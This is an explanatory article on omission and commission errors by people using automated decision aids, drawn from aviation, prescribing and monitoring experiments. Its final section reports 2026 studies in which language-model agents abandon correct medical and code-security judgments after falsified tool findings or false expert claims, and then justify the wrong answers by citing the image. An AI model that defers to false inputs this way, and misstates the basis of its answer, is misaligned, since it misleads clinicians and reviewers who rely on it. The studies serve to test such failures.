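# Errors of omission and errors of commission with automated decision aids

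## What is the difference between an error of omission and an error of commission?

A decision aid is an automated system that alerts a person to something or recommends an action but leaves the decision to the person. Examples include collision warnings in vehicles, drug alerts in prescribing software, programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and spell-checkers. People who use these aids can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a real problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on or accepts an alert or recommendation that other available information shows to be wrong. Researchers studying pilots drew this distinction in the 1990s, and others have since applied it to medicine and other fields where software advises people.

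A pilot makes an omission error when an aircraft on autopilot drifts off its altitude without an alert and the pilot does not correct it, although the altimeter shows a different altitude from the flight plan. Commission errors occurred in a simulator experiment in which one engine was on fire and an automated checklist advised the crew to shut down the other. Most of the pilots with this checklist did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses both cases and stresses that evidence against the aid was available in each. If a pilot follows a faulty navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts, the paper does not count this as bias, and by the definition above it is not a commission error either.

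### Alerts and recommendations

Some decision aids alert users to a change that may need a response, some recommend a response, and many do both. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link omission errors to the alerting function and commission errors to the recommending function. Users may miss a change if the aid fails to alert them to it, and they may act wrongly if they follow an incorrect recommendation.

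The pairing is a good first approximation, but it has exceptions. Alarms can be false, and a person who acts on a false alarm has followed the aid into an error, as the crew with the checklist did. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme for NASA, therefore counts it as a commission error when people follow a wrong directive or a wrong warning without checking it or in spite of contrary information. Recommendations can also lead to errors of omission, because they can be incomplete and a reader may overlook whatever they leave out. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, anticipates errors of both kinds among clinicians who use such models. Its example of commission is a doctor who starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

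So the type of aid matters less than its output in a given case. An aid that either gives a signal or doesn't can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, name these four outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise.

| | The aid signals | The aid is silent |
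|---|---|---|
| A problem is present | Hit: acting is right | Miss: doing nothing because of the silence is an omission error |
| No problem is present | False alarm: acting on the signal is a commission error | Correct rejection: doing nothing is right |

A spell-checker misses an error when it fails to underline a misspelled word, and it raises a false alarm when it underlines a correctly spelled surname. A case in which an aid is wrong in either way is called an error opportunity. Experimenters deliberately include such cases. In one of Skitka's studies, students had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flying task. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

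People also err when the aid is right, for instance by dismissing a correct alarm. That mistake comes from following the aid too little, and it is neither an error of omission nor an error of commission.

### Automation bias, reliance and compliance

In a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both errors to what they called automation bias, in which people use the aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, for searching out information and weighing it carefully. The pilot takes a warning to mean trouble and no warning to mean safety, instead of scanning the gauges.

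In their wording, automation bias means the errors that the shortcut produces. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes in full another version of the definition, in which automation bias is the tendency to take the shortcut and the errors are its results. It seems better to keep the name for the tendency, because with a good aid the shortcut gives the right answer most of the time, and an error appears only when the aid fails.

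Another pair of terms, compliance and reliance, describes how people respond to a warning system, whether or not the system is right. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting because the system has signalled, from reliance, which means taking no action because it has not. A driver who brakes at a collision warning complies, and a driver who keeps her speed because the warning light is off relies; both respond appropriately if the system is working correctly.

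Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors. They also point out that inaction counts as reliance only when it is more than a coincidence, so a driver who would have kept her speed anyway was not relying on the light. Much of the literature uses "reliance" and "over-reliance" loosely for any dependence on a machine, which blurs the distinction between the two errors.

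Compliance and reliance are distinct but not fully independent. When Dixon and colleagues gave students an aid that raised many false alarms but never missed a problem, the students' performance on a second task suffered even while the aid was silent. They had probably stopped trusting the aid's silence too, although it was always correct.

### Why an error rate needs an unaided group

An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, but a single missed problem cannot show whether the aid was the cause, since people also miss problems when they work alone. Researchers therefore need to measure excess error, which is the error rate of people when the aid is wrong minus the error rate of people without the aid on the same cases.

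An experiment on prescribing shows how much this subtraction can change. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students each prescribe for nine simulated patients. Every patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the software gave correct alerts. For others, it gave none, and the students knew they had no help. For the rest, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and gave a false alert for a safe one. All students had a drug reference and were told to trust it over the alerts.

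| | No aid | Wrong aid | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug not detected (omission) | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 points |
| Safe drug withheld (commission) | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 points |

When the aid was wrong, omission errors were more frequent than commission errors, but commission errors increased about twice as much over their rate without software. Students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs without software, so the missing alerts account for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% omission rate. Hardly any students withheld the safe drug unless an alert warned against it.

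Excess error also has a limitation, because a high unaided error rate leaves less room for an increase. Unaided students caught 50.9% of the dangerous drugs, and that rate fell by a little over half when the software gave no alert. They correctly prescribed 92.6% of the safe drugs, and false alerts reduced that rate by about three fifths. As proportions of unaided success, the two effects are similar.

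It is less clear whether commission errors have an unaided rate. Skitka could compare omission errors directly: students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. She held that commission errors allowed no such comparison, because students without the aid had no directive to follow. Lyell and colleagues made a comparison possible by counting how often a safe drug was wrongly withheld, whatever the cause.

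Medical studies often report the same facts as sensitivity, the share of real problems caught, and specificity, the share of problem-free cases correctly left alone. Both measures can describe the aid, the person, or the two together, and Alberdi and colleagues argue that safety depends on the combination. Omission errors lower the sensitivity of the combination, and commission errors after false alarms lower its specificity. In the prescribing experiment, the students caught 50.9% of dangerous drugs when working alone, 22.2% when the software failed to warn them, and 91.7% when it gave a correct alert. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

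### Borderline cases

Some aids display a verdict on every case, including "normal" when they detect no problem. Suppose a radiologist sees a "normal" verdict on an image that contains a cancer and sends the patient home. Her error sounds like omission because she missed a real problem, but also like commission because she accepted a wrong output. It fits omission better in Meyer's terms, since Alberdi and colleagues describe reliance as a response to a system that indicates things are OK.

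Commission error is the more consistent label, because the radiologist had an explicit verdict that she could have checked against the image, just as she could have checked a wrong verdict of "cancer". An omission error then requires that the aid gave no verdict. This choice has some practical importance, because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Grouping explicit reassurance with the absence of a verdict would hide any such difference. However, studies differ on where they draw the line, so the same missed cancer can count as an omission in one and a commission in another.

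Following a wrong recommendation to do nothing is also a commission error. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear power plant. In one version, the gauges show that the reactor core is overheating, but the computer, after a manual request to check again, reports that all systems are fine. If the computer is wrong, a supervisor who leaves the reactor running makes a commission error despite taking no action.

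Few students leaned that way. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged −0.38 when the gauges indicated a shutdown and +0.36 when the computer did, so they tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown. This seems to conflict with the report that "normal" verdicts are the most persuasive, but the situations differ. The students saw both indications side by side, with the reliability of each, whereas a clinician who sees "normal" has to look for contrary evidence and may not do so.

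Detection software can also mark healthy tissue and leave a cancer unmarked elsewhere in the same image. This is both a false alarm and a miss, so it can lead to either error. A radiologist who overlooks the cancer because it is unmarked makes an omission error. A radiologist who orders further tests because of the mark on healthy tissue makes a commission error. The patient does have cancer, however, so testing happens to be the right decision, and a study that scores results by patient and ignores location will count it as a success.

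The crew with the burning engine is a simpler case, although the checklist also pointed to the wrong place. They knew there was a fire and took one wrong action because of one wrong recommendation, so they made only an error of commission.

In all of these cases, an error is one of commission if the person went along with something the aid put out and one of omission if the person went along with the absence of any output, regardless of whether the person acted. In the prescribing experiment, the students who made an omission error typically prescribed a dangerous drug, and those who made a commission error refrained from prescribing a safe one.

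### Other meanings of the two words

Engineers who analyse human error, notably in nuclear safety, have long used "omission" and "commission" for steps in a procedure, whether or not a decision aid is involved. An operator who skips a step makes an error of omission, and an operator who performs it wrongly makes an error of commission. A student who prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared has performed a step wrongly, so the error is one of commission in the engineers' sense, but it is one of omission in the sense that applies to decision aids. Skitka did not count an omission error when a participant pressed the wrong button after an event that the aid had not announced, because any response showed that the participant had noticed the event. An engineer would have recorded an error of commission in that case.

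Omission bias, a term from moral psychology, is the tendency to judge a harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful action. Suppose a tennis player knows that a dish contains something his opponent is allergic to. Most people think it is worse for him to recommend the dish than to keep quiet while his opponent orders it. Omission bias concerns how people judge conduct, whereas an omission error is a failure to notice or respond to a problem. The pilot let his aircraft drift because he did not notice the drift, not because he preferred inaction. Omission bias could even lead people to excuse a commission error if the error is to withhold a drug that the patient needs, as it was for the medical students.

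## How did the first experiments show that both errors occur?

The first evidence came from flight simulators at NASA's Ames Research Center. Around 1990, researchers there tested electronic versions of the checklists that airline crews work through on every flight. US accident investigators had named improper use of checklists as a factor in several recent accidents, and software that tracks skipped items looked like a remedy. The tests suggested that the software could also lead crews to make new mistakes. Kathleen Mosier, one of the researchers, spent much of the following decade studying those mistakes, often with the psychologist Linda Skitka. The researchers moved from testing airline crews to testing individual pilots and then students, which made the experiments less realistic but gave them more control over the conditions.

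### The engine-shutdown simulation

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. One electronic checklist required the crew to confirm each item after completing it. The other detected completed items automatically and needed no confirmation. Twelve crews from one major airline each flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip using one of these checklists.

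*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) also compared two electronic checklists with paper, in the engine emergency described earlier, where the automated monitors pointed to one engine and the ordinary gauges pointed to the other. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, 75% of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

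A crew can shut down the wrong engine with any kind of checklist, so the paper group's error rate serves as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves an excess of 50 percentage points. The baseline is close to an unaided rate for this commission error, and later experiments in the programme had no such rate for comparison.

However, the groups were probably tiny. The engine emergency was probably part of the simulation that Degani and Palmer described. If so, about four crews used each type of checklist, and the percentages represent three crews and one crew. If one crew in each group had decided differently, the gap would have disappeared. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about half the time. The study is better evidence that trained crews can make this error than of how much the automatic checklist contributed to it.

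Mosier and her colleagues also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. They concluded that both memorised steps and checklists that report the state of the aircraft can discourage crews from gathering information. On this account, a well-rehearsed routine can stop a crew from looking at the engine gauges, just as a computer can.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

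For the 1998 study that defined automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers recruited pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. They could make omission errors by missing problems that the automation had not detected, and a commission error by acting on a false engine fire alert.

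Aviation Today reported that nearly all the pilots shut the engine down in response to the false warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during their preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

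In those answers, given with time to think, the pilots rejected a policy of obeying every fire warning. That policy might be reasonable for a cautious pilot, because ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing a healthy engine, but it can't explain away the shutdown by pilots who rejected it. In the simulator, they broke a rule they knew and agreed with.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in this study and a later one justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire, though none had been present. She calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience contributes to it, because experienced pilots know what the instruments should look like during a fire and may see the readings they expect instead of the actual ones.

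A pilot with a false memory may have glanced at the instruments and misread them, or may never have looked and filled in the memory afterwards. In either case, an accident investigator who relied on the pilot's honest account would conclude that the pilot had checked the warning before acting. Researchers who want to know whether people verify an aid's output therefore need to record what people look at, or at least what they do, rather than only ask them.

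The experimenters also varied how far the pilots had to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When the researchers later divided the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than an experimental result, because careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking.

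Skitka lists the 1998 study among those in which omission and commission errors were both common. Every pilot in the study had the automation, so there was no unaided group with which to compare omissions. Until then, the research group had only assumed that automation made people less vigilant.

### The student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested that assumption on 80 undergraduates. Half worked with a decision aid and half without, and both groups faced the same events.

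Skitka describes the task in her report to NASA. The students sat alone in front of a screen divided into four parts. In one part, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a constantly moving circle, which took most of their attention. Another part showed a map on which a pink square travelled past red and blue triangles. Each time the square touched a triangle, the student had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. In a third part, the student had to watch gauges and press the button for any gauge that entered its red zone, or a reset button if three did so at once. If the student did not respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed.

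The fourth part of the screen was for the aid, which announced each event and recommended a response. The students could do everything the aid did by looking at the map and the gauges themselves.

After two five-minute practice runs with feedback, the students flew eight trials of eight minutes and twenty seconds each. The trials contained 100 events: 22 triangles on the map, 22 triple-gauge events and 56 single-gauge events. The aid handled 88 correctly, was silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters spread each set of six failures evenly over the three event types and varied the order of the trials between students.

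The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that all other instruments were always accurate. This made the errors unambiguous, because whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed, the gauge was right. In a real cockpit, the gauge might be broken. When the experimenters asked afterwards, all the aided students recalled that the gauges were accurate. Three of the 40 said that the aid was 100% reliable, but they also estimated elsewhere on the questionnaire that it had sometimes failed.

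### What the aid gained and lost

The group with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the group without it missed 0.18 (3%). Because the events were identical and only one group had the aid, a general human tendency to lose concentration can hardly explain the difference of about 38 percentage points. This was the first direct evidence in the research programme that the aid itself caused omissions.

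Unaided students missed only 3% of the six critical events, yet they responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. Scoring probably explains most of this difference. Any button press, even a wrong one, was enough on a critical event, whereas an ordinary event required the right one. This rule applied to both groups, so it does not undermine the comparison between them, but the 3% measures how often unaided students overlooked an event, not how often they mishandled one.

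Overall, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid improved responses to some events and worsened responses to others, depending on what it did.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
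| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the averages in the first and last rows, and the other figures follow from her error counts. The "about 6" is the unaided total minus the two rows above it.

On the twelve events where the aid failed, students who had it gave about six fewer correct responses than students who didn't, but on the other 88 they gave about eleven more. The abstract of the published article emphasises that students without automation outperformed those with it, which is true only of the twelve failures. Reporting only the failures would make almost any aid look harmful, but reporting only the total would hide the errors that the aid introduced.

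These averages also suggest roughly how often the aid would have to fail before it did more harm than good. When it was right, it raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, and when it was wrong, it lowered that chance by about 52. At those rates, the benefit would vanish if the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This estimate assumes that students would still check as little if the aid got worse, which is doubtful, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious.

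Skitka observed that the aided students scored almost exactly as well as the aid, which was right on 88 events out of 100. The breakdown suggests that they did not simply do whatever it told them. They failed on about five of the events that the aid handled correctly and responded correctly on between five and six of the events it got wrong, so the two differences roughly cancelled out in the total score.

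The aided students' joystick control was not significantly better than that of the unaided group, and both groups rated the session as equally difficult and demanding of effort. So there is no sign that the aided students missed events because they had shifted their effort to steering.

### A discrepancy in the figures

In one passage, the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but it should be 59% if they missed an average of 2.44 events. Aviation Today's account of the published article gives an omission rate of 41%, which matches 2.44 misses, and 65% as the rate at which students followed wrong directives. The 65% in the NASA passage is therefore most likely the commission error rate, mistakenly reported as accuracy.

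The correct figures are 2.44 misses and an omission rate of 41%, which the totals also support. The three rows for the aided students add up to exactly 88.67 if the students missed 2.44 events, but to about 89 if their accuracy was 65%.

### Following wrong directives

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one of the 39 students in the analysis followed none. Nine students, or 23.1%, followed all six, and another nine followed five. The other 20 were spread fairly widely between one and four, so the errors were common across the group.

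Skitka gave no unaided rate for commission errors, reasoning that students without the aid had no directive to follow. This fits her scoring, which counted a response as a commission error if it matched the aid's wrong directive. But a student without the aid can still press a button for a gauge that is in its normal range. The student data therefore allow a comparison with unaided performance, as the paper checklists did in the engine simulation. By the subtraction in the table, unaided students made almost no mistakes at the six points where the aid gave the others wrong directives, so nearly all of the 65% seems to be excess error.

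This estimate warrants some caution because, if a wrong directive concerned a gauge that was normal, an unaided student could respond correctly by doing nothing. A near-perfect score on such events takes no skill, and it is weak evidence of how well these students would have judged a confusing situation.

Skitka acknowledged that the aid's directives always called for an action, while the instruments generally implied no action or a different one. Students who were unsure may therefore have followed the directives because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, whatever the source of the advice. Skitka later used written scenarios to separate this preference for action from a preference for the computer.

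### The students' opinion of the aid

The students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed most of the incorrect directives.

The students' errors were more closely related to what they expected the aid to do for them. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Students who thought the aid had given many wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.44, respectively.

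At one point Skitka states the opposite, that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. The contradiction disappears in her correlations, whose negative signs mean that a lower opinion of the aid went with fewer errors. Which came first is unclear, because the students filled in the questionnaire at the end. Those who had monitored the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so their low estimate of its reliability may have been a result of checking as much as a reason for it.

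### How far the results carry over to real cockpits

Both errors appeared again in a follow-up with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs, so the basic finding does not depend on a single group. However, the evidence comes largely from students, who took part for course credit, had at most ten minutes of practice, and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. Professional pilots train for years to cross-check their instruments, so one would expect them to do better.

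Almost every pilot acted on the false fire warning, which suggests that training offers little protection against commission errors. The evidence that an aid causes omission errors came entirely from students, so it doesn't show whether training protects against those. Without an aid, pilots in a real cockpit might miss far more than 3% of unannounced problems, because they have much more to watch. The aid would then increase their error rate by less than the 38 points found in students, even if pilots and students missed the same share of problems with the aid. The increase could also be larger, if Mosier is right that experience makes people see what they expect to see.

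The aid in the student experiment also failed far more often than equipment in an airliner. It was wrong on 12 events in 67 minutes, about once every five and a half minutes, whereas Mosier describes the information on modern cockpit displays as close to 100% reliable. Frequent failures give people a reason to check, and the students had clearly noticed them. People using an aid that hardly ever fails have less reason to check and less practice at catching its mistakes, so they might miss a larger share of its failures than the students did, though there would be far fewer to miss. The experiment tested only one level of reliability. Its results were also averaged over six failures, so they cannot show how students reacted to the first, which matters most with an aid that fails once in a career.

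The guarantee that the gauges were always right also limits the results. It let the experimenters be certain when a student had made an error, but working pilots and doctors have no such guarantee. When two fallible sources disagree, following the aid is sometimes the better choice, and a person who follows it and is wrong may still have checked the other source. The 65% rate applies to people who could have settled every disagreement by looking at another part of the same screen.

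Finally, a student who noticed a gauge after eleven seconds had missed the event for good. An aircraft that drifts off its altitude keeps drifting, so the pilot has more chances to notice. Under those conditions, some of the students' omissions would only have been delays. Whether a delay is harmless depends on the problem, since an engine fire allows much less time than a slow drift.

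## Do the two errors have the same cause?

Omission errors have a fairly obvious explanation. A person who leaves the monitoring to an aid stops watching the instruments, and so can't notice a problem that the aid has missed. Commission errors are harder to explain, because the students in the flying task followed most of the directives that the gauges contradicted, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

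Skitka considered three explanations. People may act on the aid's advice without looking at anything else. They may look at the other information but give it less weight than the aid's advice, which she calls discounting. Or they may prefer action to inaction when they are unsure.

Failing to look at the other evidence would cause both errors. Discounting that evidence after seeing it would be a separate cause. A preference for action would be separate too, and it might prevent some omissions, since someone eager to act is less likely to ignore a suspicious gauge reading. The cause also affects what can be done about the errors. Skitka expected that better displays and training could get people to look, but thought discounting would be very difficult, if not impossible, to correct.

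### Scenarios in which nobody has to look

To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka gave students a task that didn't require them to check the gauges. They read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and she told them how often each source was right. If they still favoured the computer, they had to be discounting the gauges. If they didn't, the errors in the flying task had probably come from not looking at the gauges.

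Seventy students read the first scenario, which was based on the engine emergency from the checklist simulation. The computer and the gauges again pointed to different engines, and each student chose between the engines 18 times. The computer and the gauges were each 50%, 80% or 90% reliable (some passages give the top level as 99%), and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, which means students had no overall preference for either. They mostly chose the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

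The average score was zero because opposite preferences cancelled out. Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some students systematically favoured the gauges and others the computer. But these preferences may have been mild. In 12 of the 18 choices, one source was more reliable than the other, and a student who always followed the better one would side with the computer six times and with the gauges six times. The other six choices were ties. A student who gave every tie to the computer would score 6/18, or +0.33, and one who gave every tie to the gauges would score −0.33. We would therefore expect the same two clusters if students used a favourite source only to break ties, without discounting the other source.

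The other two scenarios tested the preference for action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home at night in a new car. For half of them, the computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. The average was −0.01, so the students again did not favour the computer itself. They favoured whichever source gave them a reason to stop in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. The exception was an unreliable computer paired with highly reliable gauges.

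The nuclear power scenario, where students also tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, had an average of 0.04. In both studies, an average near zero is compatible with a strong preference for action. That preference raised the scores of students whose computer recommended acting and lowered the scores of students whose gauges indicated a need to act, so the two effects cancelled out.

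### Is the preference for action a bias?

The students' preference depended on what was at stake. They tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the nuclear scenario, they were more inclined to shut down the reactor if overheating could release radioactivity than if it posed no health hazard.

Skitka calls this an action bias, because some students followed the less reliable source in order to act. But following the more reliable source is not always best, because one mistake can do much more harm than the other. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating and gauges that are right 90% of the time do not. If overheating had a 50% chance beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31%. A supervisor might reasonably cut off electricity for a few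 hours to avoid a 31% risk of a radioactive release. The chance is lower if overheating is rare, but the students had no information about how common it was. Their choices look at least partly like sensible caution.

A preference for action cannot fully explain the errors in the flying task. Skitka notes that when three gauges entered the red zone together, participants tended to follow a directive to press a different button, although they had correctly pressed the reset button many times before. Both responses were actions, as were the options in the burning engine case, where the crew had to choose which engine to shut down.

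### What the scenarios can establish

Skitka found no general preference for the computer and therefore concluded that people in the flying task had not looked for other information before acting. On this view, both errors come from reduced vigilance.

This is an argument by elimination, since nobody in the scenario studies had a chance to skip a check. Students also had no joystick to hold and no ten-second limit, and they read an exact reliability for each source immediately before choosing. People who weigh two percentages sensibly on paper may still dismiss a gauge when they are busy and the computer has been right so far. The results are good evidence that students have no general belief that computers deserve more trust than gauges, but they do not show what the students in the flying task looked at. To find that out, researchers needed a task that recorded it.

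### Looking but not seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used such a task. In the study, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The software could therefore record which readings each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

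Fourteen students worked without an aid, and three groups of 14 each used a different aid. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, but misdiagnosed the next one.

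Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The rates for the three aids ranged from 36% to 50% and did not differ significantly. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the error rate was about 36 percentage points higher with an aid.

Failure to check does not fully explain why the 18 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Seven of them skipped some of the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, but the other 11 opened every one. The students who accepted the diagnosis did not open a significantly smaller share of these readings than those who caught the mistake.

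The two groups spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right, but they did differ on the wrong diagnosis. The students who caught the mistake slowed down, and those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Someone who notices a contradiction and then decides to trust the aid should need some extra time. The unchanged pace suggests that many of these students never noticed that the readings contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing".

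The timing evidence is indirect. A student could notice a contradiction and dismiss it instantly, and the comparison covers all the students who made the error, including the seven who had not opened everything. The successful students probably slowed down because they noticed the problem, so their pace does not show that slower reading would have helped the others. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, inattentive reading of contradictory information, or active discounting of it. Discounting therefore remains a possible cause, despite the scenario studies.

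It is uncertain how common each route is. Eleven out of 18 is 61%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be between about 36% and 83%. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with a similar task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and only a minority of those who had checked everything did so. Incomplete checking was the main problem in those experiments.

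### Where air traffic controllers look

A study of omissions also recorded attention directly. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often.

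This fits the simple explanation of omission errors, that people stop watching what the aid is supposed to watch for them. It also matches the seven students in the life-support task who left readings unopened, so a shared cause is plausible for those errors. But the researchers measured how often the controllers looked and did not vary it, so some other difference between the controllers could explain both how often they looked and what they missed. An eye tracker also cannot show whether a person has understood what is on the screen. Some omissions may happen even when a person looks at the right place, and radiologists can miss an unmarked cancer in more than one way.

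### One cause or two?

In the flying task, students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, which also suggests a shared cause. The correlations were 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission. Much the same was true of students who believed more strongly that they could off-load responsibility to the aid. A more direct test would be whether the students who made many omission errors also made many commission errors, but Skitka gives no figure for this.

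But other evidence suggests that the two errors differ in at least some respects. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, training that explained both errors reduced only commission errors.

A shared cause could still produce that result, because the two errors give people different opportunities to check. A wrong directive appears at a definite moment and refers to a specific gauge, so a student who has learned to be suspicious knows when and where to look. When the aid gives no prompt, the student has no such cue and must keep scanning everything, which is much harder to sustain alongside a demanding task.

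The finding that students looked at information without taking it in rules out the claim that people who make commission errors never check. It weakens Skitka's broader conclusion less, because reading a gauge inattentively is also a failure of vigilance. Of the explanations considered here, only discounting and a preference for action would apply only to commission errors. Both probably contribute to some of these errors, but neither seems to account for most of them. The evidence therefore favours the view that both kinds of error result largely from poor attention to information from sources other than the aid.

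### AI agents that receive false information from tools

In 2026, two research groups tested language models in the role of a person using an aid. Their experiments measured how the models responded to false information and are not evidence about why people make errors.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a finding that contradicted the correct answer and answered again. In one condition, the false finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call, and in another, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. A commission error was a change from the correct answer to the wrong one.

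| Model | Cases first answered correctly | Changed to wrong answer: tool | Changed to wrong answer: "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The count includes only cases that the model had already got right, so the errors probably weren't caused by an inability to read the image. In their explanations, the models almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with the image, and they usually cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. On one image, Opus 5 first described a normal, upward curve of the diaphragm. After the "radiologist" made a false statement, Opus 5 agreed and described the loss of that curve.

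Roy and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between the two conditions came from the supposed source of the finding or from its format, because the tool's finding came as structured data and the radiologist's as ordinary prose. The gap may also have arisen because the models saw the tool's finding only if they called the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in 8 of its 15 cases, and its error rate was 37.5% in those 8, compared with 20% across all 15. The researchers had planned to run 251 cases but stopped at 20, and they warn against treating any of the percentages as an estimate. All the models came from one company, and the tool was a simulation that reversed the correct answer.

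*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in software security, in which language models judged whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from static analysis software, which examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, and it compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same code.

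Deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Detection also fell significantly, by 13 to 19 percentage points, in four of the seven models added to replicate the result. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes. A false alarm seems to have led the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found.

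The models' written answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. To find out whether it was unable to refute the assurances or had not tried, Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check every claim against the code. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the original difference came from whether it checked.

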